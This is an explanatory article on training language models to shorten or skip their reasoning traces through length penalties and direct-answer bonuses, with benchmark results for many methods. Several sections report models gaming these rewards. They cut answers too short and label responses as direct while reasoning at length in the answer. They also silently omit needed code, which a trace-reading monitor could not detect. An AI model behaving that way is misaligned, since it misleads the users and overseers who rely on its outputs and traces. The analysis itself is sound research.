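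At 1.5 billion parameters, LASER-D reached 60.3% accuracy with 3,520 tokens, about a third of the original length. At 7 billion, it raised accuracy from 73.3% to 75.4% and cut responses from 8,213 tokens to 3,315. At 32 billion, the team tried only a related variant that also reduces the penalty on long wrong answers. This variant cut token use by 38% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

### Penalising the steps that add least

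All these rewards give every token in a response the same credit. Li, Li and colleagues tried to spare the useful steps with SwAP, which cuts a trace into steps of about 350 tokens and measures, after each step, the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer. The gain $g_k$ is the rise in the average log-probability per answer token.

The method applies the penalty only to right responses longer than the median right response for the same question. The total penalty grows with the excess length, and each step takes a share

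$$w_k \propto \exp(-g_k/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the shares differ. Suppose the median is 2,000 tokens and a response has 3,000. At the strength used in the experiments, the total penalty is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. If three steps have gains of 0, 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is 1, the first two each take about 0.21 of the penalty and the useful one takes 0.08. Each step also earns a reward if it lifts the probability of the right answer above its previous highest level.

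SwAP, which targets its length penalty at the least useful steps, cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on five maths benchmarks from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 and raised average accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. Spreading the same total penalty evenly over the steps gave the same average accuracy with 4,676 tokens, so SwAP's responses were a quarter shorter. However, the even penalty did better on AIME 2025, scoring 25.4% against SwAP's 23.3%.

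SwAP's measure of usefulness would penalise useful steps that don't immediately make the right answer more probable. These can include ruling out a tempting wrong approach or running a check that finds no mistake. This may be why accuracy fell, most sharply on AIME, when the team gave the step scores more weight.

### Learning from the shortest right answers

Developers can also favour short responses without subtracting anything from their reward. DRPO, a 2025 method that Nohara and colleagues tested, gives each right response the weight

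$$\omega = \exp\!\left(\frac{1 - L/C}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $C$ is the maximum length and $\lambda$ sets how strongly short responses count. With $C$ at 16,000 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, right responses of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens share the credit about 78 to 22. Because the method compares weights only among right responses, a long solution never gets a negative push, as it can under a penalty.

An even simpler method is to fine-tune the model on its own shortest correct solutions. Arora and Zanette sampled eight solutions to each training question and kept the shortest correct one. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 56.3% to 18.3%, with responses of 5,806 tokens. On MATH500, the fine-tuned model scored 78.2% with 1,407 tokens, while the model trained with the strongest length penalty scored 84.4% with 1,678.

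A likely reason is that fine-tuning trains the model to imitate short solutions but never checks whether the short solutions it then writes are correct. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that is too short to succeed gets no reward and becomes less likely. The fine-tuning set also left out every question on which all eight attempts had failed, so it contained few examples of the hardest problems. Arora and Zanette tried only three learning rates, and gentler fine-tuning might have reduced accuracy less.

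They also trained on pairs of the longest and shortest correct solutions to a question, with the shorter one marked as better. GSM8K responses fell to 506 tokens and accuracy fell to 85.9%, while the reward penalty reached 90.3% at nearly the same length. AIME responses didn't get shorter.

### How much does the design matter?

Several of these papers report models that produce shorter traces and are more accurate than the original. These models also received extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty. When Li, Li and colleagues ran SwAP without its length penalty, average accuracy still rose from 47.7% to 52.5%, and responses fell from 9,775 tokens to 5,726. Adding the penalty removed a further 2,240 tokens and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. Most of the accuracy gain, and well over half of the reduction in length, came from the other parts of the training.

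*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports a similar result for small models trained under a cap of 4,096 tokens, with and without a length penalty. Even without the penalty, training shortened responses to MATH500 questions and generally kept or improved accuracy. Adding the penalty shortened them further at about the same accuracy.

Rankings of the methods also depend on who tests them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that LASER-D shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 responses by 64% and raised accuracy by 5.3 points. In Li, Li and colleagues' evaluation, it shortened them by 37% and raised accuracy by 4.1 points. The baselines differed too, as the original model's AIME responses averaged 15,956 tokens in one evaluation and 12,571 in the other.

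A rival method may also do badly because of how a team implements it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's reward and found that models exploited it by making their responses too short. Training accuracy fell at first while the total reward rose. With $\alpha$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 2,798, 3,402, 3,085 and 2,629 tokens. The eightfold increase in the penalty made little difference, as one would expect if $\alpha$ had cancelled. The team trained its models with GRPO. If these runs divided by the standard deviation in the usual way, the comparison was unfair to Arora and Zanette's reward, since they had warned against this division.

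Nohara and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, found that Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP and DRPO all gave similar curves of accuracy against length on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They couldn't get GFPO, which filters a group's rollouts by length, to shorten responses at all. Their results suggest that the strength of the length penalty matters more than its formula. They did not test LASER or SwAP, so those may still have an advantage.

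### Penalties that start too early

Most of these experiments shorten the traces of a model that can already reason. Arora and Zanette also applied the penalty from the beginning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 53 from 32, 45, 76 and 54. Without a penalty, accuracy peaked at 67.5% after about 220 steps. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, it peaked at 59.7% after about 400 steps.

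The penalised model wrote shorter responses than the unpenalised one at any given level of accuracy. When both had reached 59% in training, it used 139 tokens per response and the other used 432. Part of the difference was in wording. The unpenalised model ended each failed attempt with "but this doesn't work", while the penalised one wrote "Nope". But a model that is still learning to search needs long successful attempts to learn from, and the penalty makes those count for less. Arora and Zanette tried only one setting on one toy problem, and they conclude that the method suits models that have already learned to reason.

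A "lazy" penalty stays off until accuracy is stable. Other methods weaken the penalty while the model is still improving. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the Light-R1 project limited the reward for short answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training, and Su and Cardie adjust the penalty continuously as the model's accuracy changes.

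Applying the length penalty only to right answers also seems to make training steadier. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) attributes this finding to a method called Short-RL but says the reason is still an open question. One plausible reason is that when wrong answers are penalised for length too, the model can raise its reward on questions it can't solve by giving up quickly. The model can't solve many questions early in training, and if it learns to give up on them, it will rarely find the long solutions that would have taught it more.

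### Shorter traces outside mathematics

Nearly all this training uses maths questions, because a program can check the answers, but the shortening carries over to other subjects. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model used 28% fewer tokens on a test of common sense and 36% fewer on logical deduction. It lost less than one point of accuracy on the first and two on the second.

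The smaller model fared much worse. The same penalty cut its responses by about half on both MATH500 and logical deduction, but its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.9% on MATH500 and from 45.0% to 32.9% on logical deduction. With the strongest penalty, its accuracy on logical deduction was 24.1%. Results on logical deduction varied a lot between runs, and training without a penalty had already lowered average accuracy to 39.0%, but the further fall as the penalty grew is hard to attribute to chance. The reward discouraged cuts that made maths answers wrong, but it was never applied to logic puzzles, so nothing stopped the model from dropping steps that those puzzles need.

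Other teams report better results. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested their maths-trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on science questions, law-school admission tests and general knowledge, and found higher accuracy with fewer tokens. *ShorterBetter* (Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports traces 50–80% shorter, with accuracy maintained, both inside and outside the training domain. The difference may come from the strength of the penalty or the choice of tests. A penalty that doesn't reduce accuracy on maths benchmarks can still reduce it elsewhere, so developers have to test for that separately.

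Training directly on another kind of task can work too. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a yes-or-no question about stories, with a penalty proportional to length, up to 0.5. The penalty improved both accuracy and efficiency. The paper suggests that long-form writing would be harder, presumably because the output is meant to be long.

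### What developers report

Some developers have described using length control in their own models. Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2025, had a length term in its reward. As Liu, Zhou and colleagues give the formula, it first places each response between the shortest and longest in its group:

$$s = 0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Kimi k1.5 adds a length term $s$ to the ordinary reward for a right answer, but adds it for a wrong answer only when $s$ is negative. If the shortest response has 1,000 tokens and the longest 3,000, $s$ is 0.5 for the shortest and -0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer therefore gets no bonus at 1,000 tokens but loses 0.5 at 3,000, as a right answer does. Unlike Arora and Zanette's reward, this one penalises long wrong answers.

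The South Korean company Naver adopted L1. Its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate stage of length training after the main reinforcement learning. Naver instructed the model to think for at most a given number of tokens, chosen from five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384. It trained with L1-Exact for about 300 steps to teach the model to follow the budget, then with L1-Max for about 100 steps to teach it to use fewer tokens where it could.

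The original L1 drew its target lengths at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, while Naver says it used fixed budgets to speed up learning. Fixed budgets may also have kept training stable. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained L1-Max with room for 16,384 tokens, its rewards fluctuated, which they attribute to the model seeing too few examples of each target. Naver's model also learned to reason before it learned to be brief, which fits the result from the number game.

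DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by contrast, was trained without a length term. The brief traces of a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra could come from a length penalty, but brevity isn't proof of one, because responses also shrank in several of the runs above that had no such penalty.

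## When does training lead a model to answer without a trace?

Training can shorten a trace until it is empty and the model goes straight to its answer. Some developers do this deliberately, by rewarding a model for skipping the trace on questions that don't need one. In other runs, the trace disappeared even though no part of the reward targeted the trace specifically.

A response without a trace can still contain reasoning. Models fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1 usually solve a problem in the trace and then write out a clean solution. Without the trace, the response still contains that solution and its working.

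### Training a model to skip the trace

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) first tested how often a model needed a trace. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each MATH500 problem 16 times with a trace and 16 times with the trace closed at the first token. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, the model was about equally accurate either way. On all but the hardest level, the trace raised the success rate for fewer than half of the problems.

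The training then aims to make direct responses as common as possible without letting accuracy fall below that of the original model. Turning this constraint into a penalty gives each response the advantage

$$A = \delta\,d + R - \bar R_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $d$ is 1 for a direct response and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the outcome reward. $\bar R_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's success rate on the question, measured over 16 responses before training. The bonus $\delta$ for skipping the trace was 0.05 in the main runs. On average, training favours direct responses to a question when

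$$\bar R_{\text{direct}} + \delta > \bar R_{\text{trace}} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar R_{\text{direct}} + \delta > \bar R_{\text{ref}}.$$

Suppose the original model solves a question 80% of the time, and the model in training solves it 82% of the time with a trace and 78% without. If each direct response earns a bonus of 0.05, the average advantage over the original model is 0.02 with a trace and 0.03 without, so training favours the direct response. If direct responses were right only 60% of the time, their average advantage would be −0.15, and training would favour the trace.

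The original model almost never skips its trace, so ordinary sampling would produce hardly any direct responses to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore fixed the first token of each rollout, so that half closed the trace immediately and half began with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright". When they ran GRPO without this step, the model never learned to answer directly.

| Benchmark | Model size | Direct responses | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after |
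|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 86.9% | 79.0%, 83.1% | 978, 480 |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 99.6% | 87.9%, 91.0% | 682, 309 |
| MATH500 | 1.5 billion | 76.8% | 80.6%, 82.0% | 4,887, 1,782 |
| MATH500 | 7 billion | 76.6% | 90.2%, 92.0% | 3,674, 1,875 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.5 billion | 40.4% | 29.4%, 31.0% | 12,073, 6,679 |
| AIME 2024 | 7 billion | 6.3% | 53.5%, 55.6% | 10,306, 8,599 |

Both models skipped the trace less often on harder tests. But the smaller model skipped it on 40% of its AIME attempts, compared with 6% for the larger one, even though AIME is harder for the smaller model. The rule for $\delta$ may explain this. If a model fails with or without a trace, the two success rates are equal and the bonus favors the direct response. Training of this kind therefore encourages a model to skip the trace on questions it can't answer either way, as well as on easy ones.

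A larger bonus strengthens this effect. With $\delta$ at 0.1, the smaller model answered 83.5% of its AIME attempts directly and scored 26.7%, compared with 0.2% answered directly and a score of 34.8% with $\delta$ at zero.

Even with no bonus, the smaller model answered 70% of GSM8K questions and half of MATH500 questions directly. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that direct responses may have an inherent advantage on easy questions. The clipping in their formula may also have contributed. The formula compares each mode's current probability with the forced 50%, and clipping leaves out correct responses from a mode above 60% and wrong responses from a mode below 40%. Updates then mostly make the more common mode less likely and the rarer one more likely, which pulls the model towards an even split. This pull can be overcome, since the model answered only 0.2% of AIME questions directly.

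The training used only maths problems, but the model's learned choice of when to skip the trace seems to transfer to other subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the original 7-billion-parameter model scores 12 points lower when it answers without a trace. The trained model skipped the trace on only 16% of those questions and kept its accuracy.

### When one mode takes over

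Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model two special opening tokens, one for a short response and one for a long trace. They first fine-tuned it on pairs of short and long solutions so that it could produce both. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, where a correct short response received a reward of 1, a correct long response received slightly less, and a wrong response of either kind received −1.

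Under ordinary GRPO, the model almost stopped using the long mode within 120 training steps. By then, fewer than ten of the 1,024 responses sampled at each step were long. The model gave short responses to easy and hard questions alike.

GRPO's division by length, which Fang and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation. The division makes the token that opens a long response change more slowly than the one that opens a short response. But advantages within a group sum to zero, so if the short responses to a question do worse than the long ones, their opening token is pushed down more than the long responses' opening token is pushed up. If every short response had one length and every long response another, the division would change the speed of the update but not its direction.

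Lengths also differ between questions, which can change the direction of training. Suppose short and long responses have 300 and 2,000 tokens on an easy question, and 1,500 and 12,000 on a hard one. If short responses do better on the easy question and worse on the hard one by the same margin, the easy question affects the opening token about five times as strongly. The model uses the same weights for both questions, so it drifts towards short responses on both.

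Fang and colleagues fixed the collapse by giving the opening token a constant weight of 0.001 and averaging the loss over the remaining tokens separately. The model then used the long mode more often at first, because it was more accurate, and less often later as the short responses improved. The finished model used the short mode on 87% of GSM8K questions, 48% of MATH500 questions and no AIME questions. Accuracy stayed about the same on GSM8K and AIME but fell from 86.1% to 81.8% on MATH500. Some of that drop came from the fine-tuning that taught the model the two modes, before reinforcement learning began.

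Collapse can happen without any division by length. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the choice of mode as self-reinforcing: a mode with a slightly higher reward gets more samples, which bring more reinforcement, until the other mode disappears. If $p$ is the probability of a direct response, the plain policy gradient changes its log-odds on average by an amount proportional to

$$p(1-p)\left(\bar R_{\text{direct}} - \bar R_{\text{trace}}\right).$$

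The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the modes are equally common and about 0.01 when one of them accounts for 99% of the samples. A model that writes a trace in only 1% of samples is therefore about 25 times slower to learn that a trace would help. Settling on the better mode does no harm for a single question, but it becomes a problem when a preference learned on easy questions spreads to hard ones before the model has learned to tell them apart.

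*AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports the same collapse, in which the model answers every question directly, however complex. It trains the mode-switching token with a separate term. *Learning When to Think* uses a forced warm-up, a cap on each mode and a penalty for imbalance. According to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, AutoThink inserts an ellipsis that triggers a random choice of mode, which produces both kinds of response, and then trains in several stages. All of these methods add something to the outcome reward or its update to keep both modes in use.

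A bonus for direct responses also creates an incentive to label a response as direct when it isn't. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) points out that a model can emit the tag for an empty trace, reason at length in the answer, and still receive the bonus. Some methods prevent this by capping the length of direct responses, but a cap low enough to catch hidden reasoning on easy questions flags almost every direct response to a hard question. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* sets a separate cap for each question, based on the length of the solution the model writes after a full trace.

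Zhang and colleagues looked for reasoning in direct responses by counting those that contained words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The share hardly changed in their smaller model. In the larger one it rose from 0.9% to 4.2%, which they call a slight increase. The share is still small, but it more than quadrupled, and a keyword search would miss reasoning that doesn't use such words.

### A length reward that removed the trace

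*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* gave its models no separate mode to choose. Its "powered length penalty" gives a wrong answer 0 and a right answer of $L$ tokens

$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 4, cutting a correct answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its reward from 1.2 to 1.4, while cutting one from 10,000 tokens to 2,500 raises it only from 1.04 to 1.08. The reward therefore encourages brevity mainly where responses are already short, usually on easy questions.

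Every response from the original model contained a trace. After training, only 26 of 1,319 responses on GSM8K and 162 of 500 on MATH500 contained one, while all 30 on AIME 2024 still did. The GSM8K result surprised the researchers, who report it under the heading "Thought disappears".

The trace was probably the easiest part to drop because the answer repeated much of it. In one example, about how much more money two friends need to raise, the original model did two sums in its trace and repeated them in its answer, using 265 tokens. The trained model did them once, in 54 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the trace before any training lowered its score by less than 3 points on GSM8K but by 29 points on AIME.

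The paper concludes that the model can distinguish questions simple enough to answer without a trace. That is plausible, but all the training questions came from GSM8K. The model may have kept writing traces on AIME partly because AIME problems look so different from the questions on which it learned to omit them.

Accuracy dropped sharply when the reward for brevity became too strong. Raising $\alpha$ from 8 to 10 cut the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 responses from 1,362 tokens to 816 and its accuracy from 88.5% to 78.9%. The paper had attributed such drops to methods that subtract a penalty from 1. A strong penalty can leave a long right answer with a reward close to zero, so training hardly favors it over a wrong one. Accuracy then falls sharply once responses become shorter than the model needs to solve the problem. Adding a bonus to 1 instead keeps the reward for every right answer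 well above the reward for a wrong one.

The bonus is closer to a penalty than it seems. Dividing rewards between 1 and 1.4 by 1.4 turns them into rewards between 0.71 and 1, with wrong answers still at 0. The bonus is therefore equivalent to a penalty of at most 0.29 with larger updates, and if $\alpha$ is large enough, the model can again earn more by giving up accuracy for shorter responses. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time with 400 tokens and 60% of the time with 100. With $\alpha$ at 4, its expected reward is 0.90 for the longer response and 0.84 for the shorter one. With $\alpha$ at 10, the expected rewards are 1.13 and 1.20, so the shorter response earns more despite being 15 points less accurate.

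### Traces that vanish without a length penalty

A trace can also disappear when length has no price at all. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, studied rewards for tasks such as writing proofs, where no program can check the answer. Instead of checking an answer, their method measures how probable the model finds a reference answer $a^*$ after writing a trace $z$ for the question $x$:

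$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, one Llama and one Qwen. The table gives the average number of tokens in the trace alone. An empty trace counts as 5 tokens because of its tags.

| Training data | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 327 | 299 | 222 | 381 |
| DeepScaleR (maths with short answers) | 355 | 437 | 218 | 533 |
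| NuminaProof (proofs) | 474 | 9 | 226 | 5 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 134 | 14 | 84 | 17 |

Traces got shorter early in training on all four datasets. They recovered on the two maths datasets with checkable answers but stayed almost empty on proofs and general instructions. On the maths datasets, neither a plain outcome reward nor a reward equal to the probability itself caused this early shortening.

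Kwiatkowski and colleagues have a good explanation for the dip. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems from the untrained models. For a given problem, longer traces tended to make the reference answer less probable, and the models assigned it a higher probability straight after the question than after their own traces. The logarithm makes such differences count even when the answer is improbable. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log-probability but only 0.009 to the probability.

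The researchers are much less sure why the traces on proofs never recovered. Long traces may take longer to improve because it is harder to work out which of their tokens helped. But that would not explain why only the log-probability reward causes a dip on maths problems. It also suggests that forcing traces to stay long should help, and doing so didn't. Alternatively, the model may be able to reason in its internal layers while it writes a long answer, which a short answer has too few tokens to allow.

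A simpler explanation is that the program computes the reward by scoring each token of the reference proof given all the proof's earlier tokens. After the first few lines, the model can predict the next step from the steps before it, so a trace adds little. A reference answer that is a single number has no earlier steps for the model to use.

Several attempts to keep the traces failed to make them useful. Penalising short traces or drift from the original model preserved the traces' length but made the reference answers less probable. Before reinforcement learning, the team also fine-tuned a model to predict answers after its own traces. Its traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but it only matched a model fine-tuned to answer without a trace. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier study, which trained about ten times longer with a related reward, eventually beat such fine-tuning.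 The traces may therefore have vanished only because they were not yet useful.

A vision-language model produced a similar result with an ordinary outcome reward. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct with GRPO on questions about where objects are in an image. Response length dropped sharply early in training and stayed low, while accuracy on a separate test rose from 55.6% to between 63.6% and 68.3%, depending on which parts of the model they trained.

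The traces became a formality but didn't vanish completely, probably because the reward included a point for using the right tags. When asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, the model wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and then answered "box". Accuracy improved even when the team froze the language model, so at least some of the gain may have come from better perception of the image.

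Zhou and colleagues then added 0.001 to the reward for every token. Responses became much longer, but accuracy stayed roughly level. In one example, the model repeatedly listed where a giraffe was not, until it reached the token limit.

When Zhou and colleagues started from the base model, which had no instruction tuning, responses first shortened as the model stopped writing HTML code, then grew along with accuracy. They regard this as the more genuine kind of reasoning. But the base model's accuracy rose from 31.4% to 59.5%, still below that of the instruction-tuned models, whose traces were trivial. The different starting points make it hard to tell how much the longer responses contributed.

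### The conditions that recur

In most of these runs, the model could already answer many of the questions fairly well without a trace, and the traces it wrote early in training did little to raise its reward. Easy questions create both conditions. A length penalty or a bonus for direct responses makes an empty trace more likely, but the proofs and the image questions show that neither is necessary.

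If these conditions matter, training should have the opposite effect on hard questions that a model answers badly without a trace. *TACLer* (2026) warns that a model trained only to answer directly may compensate by writing more steps in the answer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using prompts that supplied an empty trace. Before training, the model solved 17% of AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 with the empty trace and 74% when it could write its own. Training raised the 17% to 43%, while the average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200 and words of reflection such as "wait" became ten times as common.

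Zhu and colleagues argue that the training mostly revived reasoning the model already used in its traces. When they tripled the change that training had made to the weights, about half of the responses contained the tag that closes a trace, usually near the end of the response, although the prompt had already closed the trace. When they reset the small part of the trained model's activations that best separated its two modes, three quarters of the gain disappeared. The prompt kept the trace empty throughout, but much of the reasoning came back in the answer.

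## Where does the reasoning go when the trace gets shorter?

Suppose a model has to work out 17 × 24 + 56 and pick the answer from four options. Before training, its trace multiplies 17 by 24 to get 408, repeats the multiplication as a check, adds 56 and arrives at 464. After training with a length penalty the trace is shorter and the answer is still 464. At least four changes could explain this:

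- The model has dropped the second multiplication, which changed nothing. This is deletion of redundant text.
- The network now computes 17 × 24 in its layers, and the model writes down only the final sum. This is internalisation.
- The model has switched to a cheaper method. It notes that 7 × 4 + 6 ends in 4 and picks the only option ending in 4, which works until two options do.
- The model closes its trace early and does the working in the answer.

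All four can leave benchmark accuracy unchanged, and several can happen in one training run. Telling them apart takes other measurements, ideally compared with those from a copy of the same model trained without the penalty.

| What happened | Accuracy when the model may write only its final answer | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Same as the comparison copy | Cutting the same passages from old traces does no harm |
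| Internalisation | Higher than the comparison copy | Traces skip steps the answer depends on, and accuracy holds on problems that defeat shortcuts |
| Cheaper method | Higher only where the shortcut works | Errors cluster where the shortcut fails, and asking for full working restores accuracy |
| Working moved to the answer | Same as the comparison copy | Answers contain more steps, and accuracy falls when their length is limited |

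### Less backtracking

The best evidence for deletion comes from LASER, which gives a bonus for correct answers within a target length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each AIME 2024 problem at successive points in training and used GPT-4.1-mini to label the reasoning behaviours in them. Backtracking (abandoning a line of work and returning to an earlier point) fell from over 30% of labelled behaviours to just above 10%. The shares of verification and enumeration (going through cases one by one) stayed stable, while subgoal setting rose slightly.

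The labelled run used a LASER variant that penalises long wrong answers less. By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME responses were about a third of their original length, and its accuracy was 2.6 points higher. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that training preserved the core reasoning and removed unnecessary backtracking.

The conclusion is plausible, but the figures are shares, so a behaviour can keep the same share while occurring less often in a much shorter response. Suppose a response used to contain 60 labelled behaviours, 12 of them checks. If it now contains 20, 4 of them checks, verification still makes up 20%, but the model checks its work a third as often. The shares also have to add up to 100%. Backtracking lost 20 points and the other three behaviours barely changed, so most of those points must have gone to behaviours that the chart leaves out.

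So the model probably also verified less, yet its accuracy did not fall. Either most of the lost checks were redundant, or the extra maths training made up for losing them. Training a copy for as long without the bonus would help to distinguish these explanations.

Shorter responses only partly explain the decline in backtracking. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also counted seven expressions, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "try again", and found that they became rarer per token as responses shrank. Later in training, these expressions became more common again while responses stayed short, which suggests that the model was still reconsidering its work but in fewer words.

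A length penalty discourages backtracking without measuring whether it is useful. When researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using Arora and Zanette's reward, the longest correct response to a question contained "wait", a word that often signals backtracking, more often per token than the shortest correct one. Reinforcing the shortest responses therefore makes the word rarer.

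*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) tested whether such words matter by lowering the probability of eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm" and "however", as the model wrote, without retraining it. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy barely fell at any level of difficulty. The share of failures that the paper attributed to excessive reflection or running out of space dropped from 86% to 37%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, inserting a single "wait" made another one about a hundred times as likely. Some backtracking may therefore be a self-reinforcing verbal habit. But a model that is discouraged from writing "wait" can still reconsider using other words, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the words are unnecessary than that reconsidering is unnecessary.

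Some of the shortening is only in wording. On MATH500, the original model tended to explain an idea at length, while the model trained with LASER-D wrote it as a formula. "200 − 174" expresses the same step as "Subtract the amount already raised from the goal" in fewer tokens.

### When the trace has little to spare

Those models had learned to write from DeepSeek-R1's long traces, so they had a lot of text to lose. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a length penalty to a model that wrote briefly to begin with. This was Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on short worked solutions to school maths problems, with responses to GSM8K questions averaging 78 tokens. Its reward was

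$$R = c - 0.005\,L,$$

with $c$ for correctness (1 or 0) and $L$ for length in tokens. The last column below applies this formula to the reported averages.

| Training step | Average response on GSM8K | Accuracy | Implied average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 tokens | 53.9% | 0.147 |
| 30 | 48.2 tokens | 41.6% | 0.175 |
| 50 | 29.4 tokens | 35.6% | 0.209 |

Accuracy fell on three other sets of arithmetic word problems too. On MultiArith, the easiest, it went from 97.8% to 83.9%.

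If the model had learned to do the missing steps internally, accuracy should have held up. Instead, it seems to have dropped steps it needed. The reward encouraged this, because a typical response initially lost 0.39 to the penalty, and saving 49 tokens raised the reward by more than the 18-point drop in accuracy lowered it. *Selective Latent Thinking* presents the run as evidence that penalising the length of written reasoning isn't enough, to support its own method of compressing reasoning into hidden states. But a gentler penalty might have preserved accuracy, and 50 training steps may be too few for a model to learn to do the work internally.

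### Cheaper methods

A penalty can also change how a model approaches a task. The Qwen3-4B experiments included two tests very different from the maths problems used in training. The first test used a version of the model trained for 100 steps with a penalty strength of $\alpha = 0.4$. This version's accuracy on AIME 2025 had held up, so a maths benchmark would not have revealed the change in its behaviour on this test.

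The model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained one, "independant". Before training, it recited the text word by word, checked each word, and gave the right count in 94% of attempts. After training, it was right in 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word and reported no mistakes.

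With 100 attempts per model, this is about 16 errors after training, compared with 6 before. About 8 of the 16 came from checking by paragraph, so the change of method accounts for most of the increase. The trained model went back to checking every word when the prompt asked it to work step by step, so it could still use the slower method.

The model chose between the two methods at the beginning of the trace, before it had generated many tokens. We would expect this when every token in a rollout gets the same credit, because the reward for a short response then also reinforces its opening plan.

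The result is tentative because it rests on one text with one mistake, and a gap of ten points is only about 2.3 times the standard error. The test also compared the penalised model with the original, not with a copy given the same maths training without a penalty, so the training itself may have contributed to the result.

In the second test, which involved code editing, the model had to take a method out of a class, turn it into a standalone function, and return the complete program. The version tested had received 60 further training steps with $\alpha$ at 0.6, and its success rate dropped sharply on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began to copy out the class, but it often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out the methods that should have followed.

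None of the missing methods needed changing. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method had to call the new function, the model's performance recovered fully. The model had made the edit but left out code it only had to copy. The penalty counted tokens in both the answer and the trace, so leaving out unchanged code saved tokens just as leaving out a check did.

An answer with missing code still fails someone who asked for the complete program. A language model that read the traces could not detect that code would be missing from the answers.

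### Working that moves into the answer

In the runs described so far, the reasoning that remained was mostly in the trace. When training empties the trace, the model often reasons in the answer instead. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* reports that after training, its 7-billion-parameter model hardly ever wrote a trace on GSM8K, but its responses still averaged 218 tokens, down from 1,629. A bare answer to one of these questions is a single number. Counting only the tokens in the trace would therefore suggest that almost all the written reasoning had gone, when much of what remained had moved into the answer.

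School maths needs little working, but much longer reasoning can also move out of the trace and into the answer. AutoThink, which teaches a model when to skip the trace, gives a higher reward for a correct answer if the model answers directly. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* tested the model from the first of AutoThink's three training stages on AIME 2024. Responses that counted as direct averaged 10,845 tokens, while those with a trace averaged 11,976. In one example, the model closed the trace immediately, reasoned at length with "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then produced the closing tag again.

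A 2025 paper on AutoThink, also titled *Learning When to Think*, gives a more favourable account. It reports that training made words of self-questioning much rarer per 1,000 tokens, especially in direct responses. The two findings are compatible because the paper counted these words on MATH500, which is easier than AIME, and a long response can contain a lot of reasoning even if such words are sparse. Later training also shortened direct responses, which were down to 4,537 tokens on AIME 2024 by the third stage.

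To stop the model from moving its reasoning into the answer, *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* set the limit for direct responses at twice the average length of the solutions the model wrote after a trace. A correct direct response within the limit earned 2, a correct answer after a trace earned 1, and any direct response over the limit earned −2. Direct responses on AIME 2024 then averaged 995 tokens, but the model gave them in only 1.7% of its attempts, compared with 22.8% for first-stage AutoThink. Without room to reason in the answer, it went back to writing traces. Most of AutoThink's direct responses probably depended on reasoning in the answer, although the two runs also differed in other ways.

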